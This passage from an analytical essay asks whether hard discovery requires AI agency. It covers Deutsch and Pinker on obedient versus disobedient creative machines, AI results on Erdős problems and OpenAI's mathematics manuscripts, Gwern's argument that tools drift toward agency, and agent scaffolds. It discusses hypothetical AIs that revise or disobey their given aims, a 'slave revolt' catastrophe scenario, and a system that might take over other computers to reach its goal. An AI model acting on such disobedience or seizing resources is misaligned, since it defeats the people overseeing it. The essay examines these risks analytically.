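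In a contest between people with tools and a misaligned system, the product is what counts. A new vaccine protects people whether or not its inventor was creative in the ontological sense. The process matters only if it limits which products are possible, and Franceschelli and Musolesi think it does. A language model continues text in ways that are likely under its model of human language, so they expect it to follow the rules of a field rather than break them, unless later training has pushed it away from human habits. They don't think letting an agent build its own tools helps, because the same language model writes the tools.

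This argument is more convincing for a single answer than for a long search. Each step in AlphaEvolve may be an ordinary edit, but thousands of ordinary edits, with selection between them, can produce a program that the model would almost never write in one go. Franceschelli and Musolesi themselves say that a product can be creative even when every step towards it was standard.

Search has a different difficulty with transformational creativity because the evaluator contains the old rules. An evaluator based on Euclid's geometry will score any alternative low, and a person can't easily write a scoring rule for something she has not yet conceived. There is also no good test for transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi suspect that such a test may be impossible, and that people may only recognise this kind of creativity after a system has produced something like a new geometry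 or an unprecedented style of art.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

Most research proposals can't be scored automatically, so experts have to judge them. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Some wrote proposals, and others reviewed a mix of human and AI proposals without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI proposals as more novel (about 5.6 versus 4.8 on a ten-point scale) and slightly less feasible.

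The same three researchers then had people carry out the ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours on a randomly assigned proposal and wrote a short paper about the result. Blind reviewers scored the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

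The AI proposals came from a search procedure whose programmers had fixed the order of its steps. It looked up related papers, generated thousands of ideas, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The experiment shows that a system without goals can produce ideas that experts take seriously. It also shows that experts can be poor judges of whether an idea will work when they have only the proposal. Carrying out the idea is a much better test, but it takes 100 hours per idea, so nobody can do it for 1,000 ideas. The experiment used a 2024 model, and today's models may well have better ideas, but a reader would still have trouble telling which ones will work.

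The study also found that duplicates limit the value of large samples. Si and his co-authors generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. If one distinct idea in 1,000 is good, 4,000 independent samples would have a 98% chance of including a good one, while 200 distinct ideas would have only an 18% chance.

Asking a different company's model may not add much variety. In one test from *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver. These models were working as single-answer tools. A search procedure can do better if it deliberately keeps unusual candidates, as AlphaEvolve does.

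Sameness is a drawback for finding original ideas, but it could help defenders. If a misaligned agent runs on a model much like the one in the defenders' tool, the tool will probably suggest many of the same plans, and the defenders can prepare for them. This works less well if the agent has had special training or has information that the tool lacks.

Meadows had already connected creativity to the quality of feedback in his 2025 essay on The Deep Dish. He wrote that a model learning to spell gets a clear signal at every word, but nobody can define the score that would train the next Hemingway. He thought AI was extremely good at finding patterns where it could be rewarded for correct answers, and below human level where the rules are vague and answers are hard to check. The AI results of 2026 that most impressed experts came from mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. They went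 well beyond what most people expected in 2025, but they fit this part of his account.

### Erdős problems with a nearly perfect verifier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built a test from questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It built the test with Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs and a computer checks every step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these questions, selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

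Earlier tests of this kind mostly used problems whose answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that most open problems instead ask for a proof of a general statement. Lean makes many of these proofs checkable too. To prevent cheating, the checking program rejects a submission that proves a statement merely resembling the conjecture, or one that changes a definition to make the conjecture trivial. Because the check doesn't depend on the system's honesty, a person can accept a proof from a system she doesn't trust at all, but she has no such check for a business plan.

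Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, proving one conjecture and finding a counterexample to the other. The other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
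| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, including 172 failed attempts at other problems. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained three distinct arguments. They also warn that a solution to a famous problem may not contain a significant new idea, since a small, overlooked adjustment to a known method may solve even a very hard problem.

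The scores probably understate how often Astra had the right idea, because it also had to write the proof in Lean, a nearly perfect verifier that can take a lot of work to use. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an earlier example in which an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

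In these tests, Astra worked as an agent that could run programs, keep notes, delegate parts of the job to other copies and continue until it succeeded or ran out of money, so its success doesn't show that a single-answer tool could have solved the same problems. On a different set of conjectures, an agent with more equipment, including delegation and a library of papers, was no more accurate than a basic agent with few tools. This weakly suggests that elaborate agents aren't necessary, but the basic version was still an agent, so we don't know how a single-answer tool would have done.

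By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from some source, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI announced the release on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from a model the company had not made public. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, so the model did much more than search for easily checked objects.

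OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and 372 is about 9% of that. This isn't a clean success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains. OpenAI also hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve.

One striking manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the relevant zeros have a real part of 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas nobody had previously proved any fixed limit below 1. The result has a Lean proof, which somebody outside OpenAI has replicated. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like combinational creativity in Boden's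 sense. If so, a system can reach a result this strong by combining familiar ideas.

Other OpenAI results also relied heavily on earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results the company announced in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This makes the results less original than they first appeared, but just as useful to someone who only needs the answer.

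#### Whether the model was a tool or an agent

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, using about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the chatbot. The zeta result was an exception. A spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one agent with one prompt, though some took several attempts. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* contrasts this with OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on that problem for about 88 hours.

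From the outside, a system that takes one question, returns one manuscript and stops looks like a tool. OpenAI calls it an agent, which may mean only that the model could run programs or look things up while it worked. The company has published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much the system did besides think and write. The release does suggest that original mathematics doesn't require a huge team of agents. It is harder to say whether a model that thinks for three hours is already directing itself in some important way.

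#### What the checking has found

Fewer than half of the results had Lean proofs. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports Lean proofs for 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%, whereas Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports only 127 solved problems with Lean code. The figures may differ because one source counts manuscripts and the other counts problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

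These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that is a minimum, because specialists could not have read most of the papers in four days. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quoted Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

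Even a Lean proof establishes only the statement someone wrote in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the proof in the accompanying paper (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Hansen believes the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different solutions. Still, a reader who relied on the code to confirm the paper's proof would have been misled, because Lean had checked a different proof.

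People can benefit from a correct result before they understand it. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result removed technical difficulties from his own work, but he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof. Nobody had finished checking it. Deutsch's stricter definition of creativity requires new explanations, so it is doubtful that a proof counts as creative while it explains nothing to anyone. Someone who needs the theorem as a step in another argument would need only a reliable check of the proof.

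A person using such a system also has to know what to ask. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their test measures how well a system solves problems but not how well it finds them, which is the harder part in much of mathematics. OpenAI's release may contain some evidence on whether a system can find problems. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of the questions in it, because they thought those questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at the company to have come up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

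## Whether difficult discovery requires a system to direct its own thinking

A mathematician who spends an afternoon on a hard problem makes many small decisions. She drops one approach, looks up a theorem, tries a special case, and may conclude she should have asked a different question. A machine that thinks about a conjecture for three hours presumably has to make similar decisions. If making them well requires agency, a tool can't make the most difficult discoveries, however many ideas it generates, and people who want those discoveries will have to build agents. Deutsch, several philosophers of creativity and Gwern argue that creativity depends on agency, but they mean different things by agency and give different reasons.

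### Deutsch on obedience

Deutsch argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that a thinker trying to understand something invents and improves its objectives during the search, just as it invents and improves explanations. A chess engine, by contrast, has a fixed goal of checkmate or, failing that, a draw. He says that every improvement since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's search to moves likely to achieve that goal. The search for an explanation has no fixed goal, because nobody has a test that picks out true explanations in advance. People begin with a rough idea of what would solve their problem and change that idea as they learn more.

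A machine that creates explanations must therefore be able to revise its objectives, including those its makers gave it. It could learn to win at chess, but it could also play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch calls such a machine a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He thinks anyone who wants to build one must drop the usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

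If Deutsch is right, an obedient tool cannot be truly creative. It can calculate quickly and produce endless combinations, but new explanations have to come from the person using it. A truly creative AI would be a person, and he would give it full human rights. Its developers could not certify it as safe, because nobody could prove from its initial state which thoughts it would never have.

He also argues that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel makes them worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. By this reasoning, a misaligned AI with one unchangeable aim, such as making paperclips, would get stuck on problems that its human opponents could solve. The machine to worry about would be one that can change its aims. People might be able to reason with it, but it might also keep bad aims, as human criminals do.

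### Pinker's distinction between knowledge and goals

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, challenged the argument in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker. Deutsch had said that forcing powerful computers to work for people would be slavery, and that a slave revolt was the most plausible way for AI to cause a catastrophe. Pinker, following the philosopher David Hume, holds that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence. He asked why a powerful computer would mind being a slave unless somebody had programmed it to mind. Deutsch answered that a creative system can't be obedient. Pinker accepted that it might need freedom in how it tackled a problem, but said that a system people ask for a new melody or cure need not want to get up and walk around.

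Deutsch replied that if somebody in 1900 had asked what knowledge would be needed to produce as much electricity as people wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. A machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Since nobody can tell in advance which ideas a solution will need, any limit on what a machine can think about will eventually keep it from solving a problem.

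Pinker said he could see why there should be no constraints on knowledge, but asked why there should be none on goals. A thermostat has a goal in his sense, because it reduces the difference between the current temperature and a set one. Deutsch called the thermostat a non-creative system. He said a creative one would have to choose between steam engines, electrochemistry and solar energy, and to choose, it would need values it could change.

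This doesn't seem to answer Pinker. Steam and solar energy are both ways to produce electricity, and a machine can give up on one and try the other without giving up that goal. The example shows that a creative system must be able to revise its intermediate aims, but it doesn't show that the system must be able to revise its final aim.

A better example for Deutsch would be one where the final aim is a mistake. Suppose a doctor in 1750 asks for a more effective way of bleeding patients. The most useful discovery is that she should stop bleeding them, and a system that can only improve bloodletting will never make it. But a tool could tell her so and leave the decision to her. The system only has to be free to think that its instructions are wrong, not to act against them. Most of what Deutsch says about open-ended search supports only the freedom to think. To get from there to disobedience,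 he needs another premise, perhaps that a mind can't question its aims and still reliably defer to someone else when it acts. Some people do manage this, such as civil servants who carry out policies they have argued against.

Pinker also doubted that physical freedom would help much with discovery. Even chess has more possible positions than any computer could go through, so he argued that a system has to narrow its search somehow, and that letting it loose in the world is unlikely to be the best way. Deutsch said he wasn't sure it would be the best way. To address the danger, he proposed bringing AIs up as open societies bring up creative humans, as members of a society with a tradition of criticism. Pinker preferred to build AIs as tools.

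### Which AI discoveries would count against Deutsch

Important new mathematics from an obedient system is at least some evidence against Deutsch's claim. He can't easily dismiss the recent mathematical results by saying that proving theorems is more mechanical than explaining nature. In an interview with Naval (2024), *The Deutsch Files III*, he says that people create knowledge of mathematics in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology, and that only the subject matter differs. Developers also commonly train language models by rewarding properties such as correctness, the kind of method that he expects builders of a creative machine to abandon.

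Deutsch could still deny that the system had explained anything, as with the Hodge proof that perhaps nobody yet understands. When Pinker called a ChatGPT poem about electrons pretty creative, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a closer case from physics. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, simplified a set of expressions, spotted a pattern in them and proposed a general formula that was new to theoretical physics. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider this closer to induction, which extends a pattern from known cases, than to abduction, which invents a law to account for the evidence. Deutsch's explanations are more like abduction, so he could accept the result without changing his mind.

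If an obedient machine made a discovery like nuclear power, that would be much harder to reconcile with Deutsch's view. Suppose developers trained a system only on text from before some discovery and gave it a practical problem, and it kept to that problem throughout but returned an explanation from a field nobody had thought relevant. If the explanation survived expert criticism, the system would have done what Deutsch says an obedient machine can't. Several such successes would be more convincing than one, which might be a lucky combination of ideas.

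Even then Deutsch could say that the machine was a person who had not yet chosen to rebel. This would be hard to disprove, because he also thinks that testing for disobedience is paradoxical: a disobedient subject might refuse to take the test. But a limited check is possible. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that present agents can choose their next action but can't refuse to produce a response at all. If a machine like that came up with the new explanation, it would be odd to call it disobedient. And if Deutsch counted every machine that makes such a discovery as a person, whatever else it could do, we could no longer use his claim to predict which machines can make them.

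### Whether creativity requires agency by definition

Many philosophers, the best known being Berys Gaut, build agency into the meaning of "creative". Gaut says that someone who knocks over paints in a studio and accidentally makes a beautiful picture was not creative, because the picture was pure luck. An oyster isn't creative when it makes a pearl either, because it isn't an agent. According to Helliwell, in *Can AI create with flair*, Gaut also excludes mechanical search.

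Gaut calls what is missing in these cases "flair". Someone who acts with flair has a purpose, understands the field, judges when its rules apply, and evaluates the work along the way to know when to continue, change course or stop. For example, the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral noticed how burrs stuck to his trousers and spent about eight years developing Velcro. He knew what he was trying to make, and he switched from cotton to nylon because cotton wore out.

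In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes agree that nothing is creative unless the right kind of process produced it. Their main reason is that calling people creative praises them, and we praise people only for things they are responsible for. They also think that calling a sunset creative would be nonsense.

*Creativity Without Agency* (Currie and Turner, 2023) gives the most direct reply. Its example is the ceratopsids, the group of horned dinosaurs that includes Triceratops. Evolution produced a wide variety of horns and frills from one basic plan. Mutation may be random, but evolution as a whole is not, because selection favours variants that suit their surroundings. Evolution combines existing genes, explores possible body plans and occasionally opens up new ones, as when single cells gave rise to bodies with many cells. Currie and Turner agree that evolution deserves no praise,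 but they argue that while people are creative through purpose and understanding, other processes can be creative without them.

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, propose testing instead for the ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things. This explains the spilled paint quite well. The clumsy visitor could knock over paints every day for a year without making another good picture, whereas an image generator can produce good pictures on request. On this view, intentions are evidence of the ability, especially in humans, but an AI can have it without them.

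Both sides appeal to how people talk. Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, say that people are understandably reluctant to call AI creative even when it makes beautiful pictures. Pearson and colleagues found that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, with a similar trend in news articles, though they acknowledge that some of those writers may have been denying that AI is creative. Usage is a poor guide to what machines can do, since a change in how people talk doesn't change which problems a tool can solve.

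These philosophers also require a special kind of agency, which usually means acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. The flight-booking program that might fail Meadows's test for agency could fail Gaut's too, if it has no conscious desires. But a program without such desires can still be a dangerous opponent, and its plans can be as useful to it as a conscious agent's would be. We can't tell from this definition whether people can get the same plans from a tool.

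Deutsch makes a more practical objection to the evolutionary examples. He told Naval that evolution can improve things only in small steps, and that every step has to be a living organism. It can turn limbs into wings if each stage survives, but it can't produce a defence against asteroids, because they strike too rarely for a partial defence to help an organism reproduce. A person can skip the intermediate steps. An engineer, for example, can think of making wings out of paper and reject the idea without building an aeroplane.

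This limit on evolution is real, but it comes from having to build every idea to test it, not from lacking goals. A language model can propose a completely different aeroplane in one sentence, and a simulator can reject the design before anybody builds it. A search program can also keep a poor design for several rounds in case it leads to a better one. Such a system can therefore cross some gaps that evolution can't, at least where people can reliably evaluate ideas without building them.

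### Ten tests or 1,023

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose what to compute, which data to study and what to try next. This argument doesn't depend on what "creative" means. An example with a valve shows how much more a system can learn by making these choices.

Suppose a valve opens once the pressure reaches a threshold, which an engineer knows is one of 1,024 numbered settings. Each test shows whether the valve opens at one setting. If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she starts at 512. If the valve opens, the threshold is between 1 and 512. Otherwise it is between 513 and 1,024. Each test halves the possibilities, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024).

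Now suppose she has to write down all the tests in advance. To be certain of finding the threshold, she needs to test every setting from 1 to 1,023. If she left out setting 700, for example, she couldn't tell a threshold of 700 from one of 701, because every other test would give the same result in both cases.

Gwern cites a general result from research on "active learning", in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. On a simple problem, a program needs on the order of 1/ε examples to reduce its error rate to ε if it can't choose them, and on the order of log(1/ε) if it can. For an error rate of 1 in 1,024, choosing reduces the number of examples needed from roughly a thousand to roughly ten.

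The engineer can also work in batches, choosing each batch after she has seen the results of the one before.

| Batches | Tests in each batch | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With two batches, the first 31 tests divide the settings into 32 blocks of 32, and the next 31 find the threshold within the right block. A single decision between batches removes about 94 percent of the tests. A person could easily make that decision, so a tool that ran each batch and then waited for instructions would get most of the benefit. Gwern's own example of queues follows the same pattern. If customers choose the shorter of two queues instead of joining one at random, the longest expected wait falls sharply, but choosing among three or more shortens it only a little further.

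Not every task is like this. Gwern describes a robot arm that has to learn to grip an object. A collection of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a program couldn't learn to grip by studying the collection alone. The robot needs to try its best sequence of movements so far, see where it fails and try an improved one, perhaps thousands of times. Having a person approve every attempt would make the process far too slow. Similarly, AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games, then improved further by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in those games.

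#### Choosing the next step without wanting anything

An obvious reply is that the halving method, which programmers call binary search, chooses its next step but has no goals in the world. It applies a fixed rule to each result and stops when one setting is left. If the pressure gauge breaks, it doesn't look for another. A system can therefore adapt to results with hardly any agency.

The same is true of many items on Gwern's list. He says a neural network takes a kind of action when it gives more weight to some parts of its input, or spends longer on a difficult image than on an easy one. If that is agency, nearly all modern AI systems have it, and the word no longer distinguishes the ones people worry about.

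Gwern would answer that there is no natural place to stop adding agency. A program that classifies images does better if it can choose which training pictures to study, better again if it can request particular kinds of picture, and better still if it can search the internet for them. Each step gives it control over more of its surroundings. Even Google Maps affects the traffic it predicts, because drivers follow its directions. These examples are a good reason to expect pressure towards more agency, but they don't show that each step helps as much as the one before. The gains may shrink quickly, as they do in the valve example, while the risks grow once the program can act outside the computer. Gwern himself notes that the extra flexibility makes systems harder to build and can greatly increase the computing power needed to train them.

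### An agent that imitates a tool

Gwern's other argument is the one about imitation, that an agent can always act as a tool. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool, and *A* is the agent's larger set, which contains all of *T*, then

best score in *A* ≥ best score in *T*.

The inequality is true, but it compares the best strategy in each set. Training may not find the best strategy, and a larger set is harder to search. Gwern says the agent needs enough data and a horizon long enough to benefit from its exploration. With little data, an agent may keep interfering where a tool would have given the right answer.

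The score also doesn't measure what the owner may lose. A locksmith with keys to the whole building can do any job a locksmith with one key can do. The owner may still hand over only one, because the extra keys are useful only for certain jobs and a dishonest locksmith could use them to rob every flat.

More importantly, the tool would be used by a person, who can act. The inequality doesn't apply to a comparison between an agent and a person with a tool, because an agent that stops acting becomes a tool but doesn't acquire the person's judgement, contacts or legal authority. Whether the agent does better than the pair depends on how much the person slows the work and how good her decisions are. The agent will finish far ahead if she takes a day to approve each of ten tests, but it may not if she makes one good decision between two large batches.

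### When nobody can list the possible answers

In the valve example, the engineer already knew the question, the possible answers and how much each test would tell her. Researchers often know none of these. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2026 working paper, points out that solving a problem takes plans and intermediate goals as well as an understanding of the task, and that a user may be unable to specify them all in advance. The user can instead give an agent the end goal and leave the rest to it. According to the paper, this is the source of both the usefulness of agency and its risks.

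Research also requires new concepts. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, an essay on an online forum, points out that there are always more useful concepts to find. Mathematicians define a new function so that they don't have to keep its full definition in mind whenever they reason with it. Astronomers identify a new type of star, and chess players learn to recognise a new kind of position. The essay argues that a system that can model the world efficiently must be able to work with any such set of concepts, and that this requires it to be an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever does best by some standard.

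The case for goal-directed thought is roughly that a hard problem allows far more lines of thought than anyone can follow, so a person working on it has to compare ideas and continue with the better ones. That means preferring ideas that are likely to lead to a solution over those that are merely familiar. On this view, a system that chooses thoughts for where it expects them to lead, and drops them when they fail, has agency in the ordinary sense, except that its actions are thoughts.

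This is a stronger argument than the one from binary search, because no programmer can write the rule for choosing the next step. It doesn't apply to every discovery. A search program can make a lot of progress through ordinary edits if a person has written a reliable score for it to improve. But when nobody can score partial progress, something has to judge whether an unfinished idea is worth another hour, and a person can't take over that judgement if the system makes it hundreds of times in an afternoon.

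The argument shows only that the system has goals about thinking. It might aim to solve a problem by thinking about it, or to have the problem solved by any available means. Only the second aim would give it a reason to take over other computers, if they would help. Systems with these two aims would behave differently only when they got stuck and had some other way to proceed, so a system's owners could learn little about its aim from a good record on problems it could solve by thought alone. They might learn more from the kind of training it received.

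Much research also requires more than thinking. A chemist's system may need to order a compound, and a historian's may need to write to an archive. One way to keep such a system close to a tool is to let it direct its own thinking but require it to ask a person before it acts outside the computer or changes the research question. Doctoral students often work this way with their supervisors, choosing which calculations to try but getting approval for expensive equipment.

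But Deutsch's uranium example applies to supervisors too. A person approving research on electricity in 1900 might well have rejected a proposal to study an obscure heavy metal. The supervisor can reduce this problem by routinely approving a few cheap experiments that seem irrelevant. If the early steps towards the discovery cost millions, however, she will probably want an explanation first, and the system may not have one yet.

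## How training and use turn tools into agents

A research system that directs its own thinking but asks before it acts is a tool because somebody has decided to keep it one, and it may not stay one for long. Developers can train it to finish jobs on its own, and users can connect it to equipment that lets it act. In 2023, Barak had reason to think these changes would add little to a system's power, because the tool already had most of it.

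In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak compares intelligence to physical strength. The athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but Barak driving a forklift is stronger than she is, so he treats strength as a property of the driver and the machine together, and he thinks intelligence can work the same way. Developers of language models spent the vast majority of their computing on teaching the model to continue text. People can phrase almost any problem as text to continue, so a model that gets better at this becomes a general problem-solver without acquiring a goal.

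The driver can be a person or an AI agent made from the same model with a suitable prompt or further training. Barak expects that if such agents get most of their intelligence from a predictor that others can also use, there will be many competing agents rather than a single dominant one. He adds that this might not be safer.

### Where the computing goes in 2026

The argument depends on how developers divide their computing power between pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Rewards can teach a model to get things done, so a model that gets more of its ability from reinforcement learning is less like a tool.

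Developers' use of reinforcement learning has grown a great deal since 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvements came entirely from later training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The newsletter Interconnects warned against reading xAI's chart too precisely, because the vertical axis had no labels.

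The clearest exception to Barak's description is Cursor, a company that makes programming software. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more computing than the base model's pretraining. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the computing went into "additional training and RL", which includes more than reinforcement learning.

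Other evidence gives pretraining the larger share of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17% of total chip-hours for one family of models, and predicts that this share will grow. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to about 28% as the models got bigger. But in the mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the most.

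These percentages also depend on whether compute is measured in chip time or in calculations. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining and at 5–20% during reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, a calculation takes twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, so 17% of the chip time would be only about 9% of the calculations.

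"The vast majority" may still be right for some models, but it is wrong for Cursor's. The share of computing is also a poor measure of agency. A developer can use a great deal of computing to reward correct answers to mathematics questions without teaching the model to do anything except answer. Even a little practice at finishing tasks may greatly change how a model uses what it already knows.

Barak's point about sharing has held up better. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, Moonshot. However, if developers increasingly share models already trained to finish tasks, competitors will still have equal power but won't have a tool that is free of goals.

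### A loop around a predictor

The cheapest way to make an agent leaves the model unchanged. A language model does nothing until somebody gives it text, and it keeps no memory of earlier requests. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. A scaffold, meaning software around the model, can keep the notes. For a model that has to repair a program, a simple scaffold works like this:

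1. The scaffold gives the model the goal, a list of available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes the next command.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The scaffold goes back to step 1, unless the model has written that the job is finished or somebody has stopped the loop.

The loop as a whole has agency in the ordinary sense, like the program that books another flight when the seat is taken, although the model within it is still only continuing a text. Barandiaran and Almendros list five common additions: longer memory, planning, self-criticism, tools, and several models that work together. Self-criticism helps because a model can often find an error in its earlier output when prompted, but may not look for one otherwise, and the scaffold can prompt it to check after every step.

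Barandiaran and Almendros deny that the resulting system is a genuine agent, since it neither maintains itself nor sets its own norms. But they accept that a well-designed loop makes it more of a source of its own activity. As with Meadows's definition, a system that fails their test can still do harm.

Scaffolds make it fairly easy to keep agency separate, because the goal is in a text that a person wrote and can read, and the model becomes a tool again without the loop. But scaffolds can be unreliable. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that bakes a cake with 98% accuracy but still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step is 98% likely to be right and nobody corrects mistakes, a 50-step job succeeds only 36% of the time. This gives developers a reason to train the model on long jobs.

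### Why long tasks are hard to learn, and how trainers make them easier

Barak and his co-author Ben Edelman doubted in 2022 that such training would get far. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, consider a system that receives a reward only after *H* steps. If every step has a probability *q* of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is

(1 − *q*)^*H*.

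This shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. Without rewards, the system has nothing to learn from.

| Chance of a dead end at each step | 100-step tasks that succeed | 1,000-step tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | practically none |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% |

At an error rate of 5% per step, the trainer sees one success in about 170 attempts at a 100-step task. At 0.5%, she sees three successes in every five attempts. The table shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets a system handle tasks ten times as long with about the same success rate. Barak and Edelman were right that success falls exponentially with task length, but the same relationship means that a trainer who can lower *q* raises the success rate exponentially.

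Pretraining reduces the number of dead ends a model explores in reinforcement learning. A model with random weights produces gibberish, so nearly every step is a dead end, whereas a model that has read millions of programs usually writes a sensible next line. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that better text prediction led to better results from reinforcement learning. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* similarly implies that when pretraining is better, more of the remaining computing should go to reinforcement learning. With small budgets, imitating worked examples works better than reinforcement learning alone, which plateaus.

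Trainers can also give rewards along the way. In one method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, people mark individual steps of reasoning as correct or incorrect, a second model learns to predict these marks, and the main model receives a reward for each good step. If a trainer divides the 100-step task into ten equal stretches and rewards each one, even a system with a 5% error rate per step completes a stretch 60% of the time, so it starts learning immediately. It would still reach the last stretch in only 1% of attempts. The trainer can fix this by saving the state of the computer at step 90 and restarting from there repeatedly.

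Barak and Edelman thought AlphaZero had benefited from being able to return to a chess position and try another move, which they considered impossible in the real world. But a lot of software work can also be reset and tried again. Nobody can rerun a company merger or an election campaign, so training on those is still much harder.

The system can also fail less often by learning to recover from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake at 5% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.5% of steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and success on the 100-step task rises from 0.6% to 61%. Training on long tasks therefore strongly rewards a system for recovering when something goes wrong.

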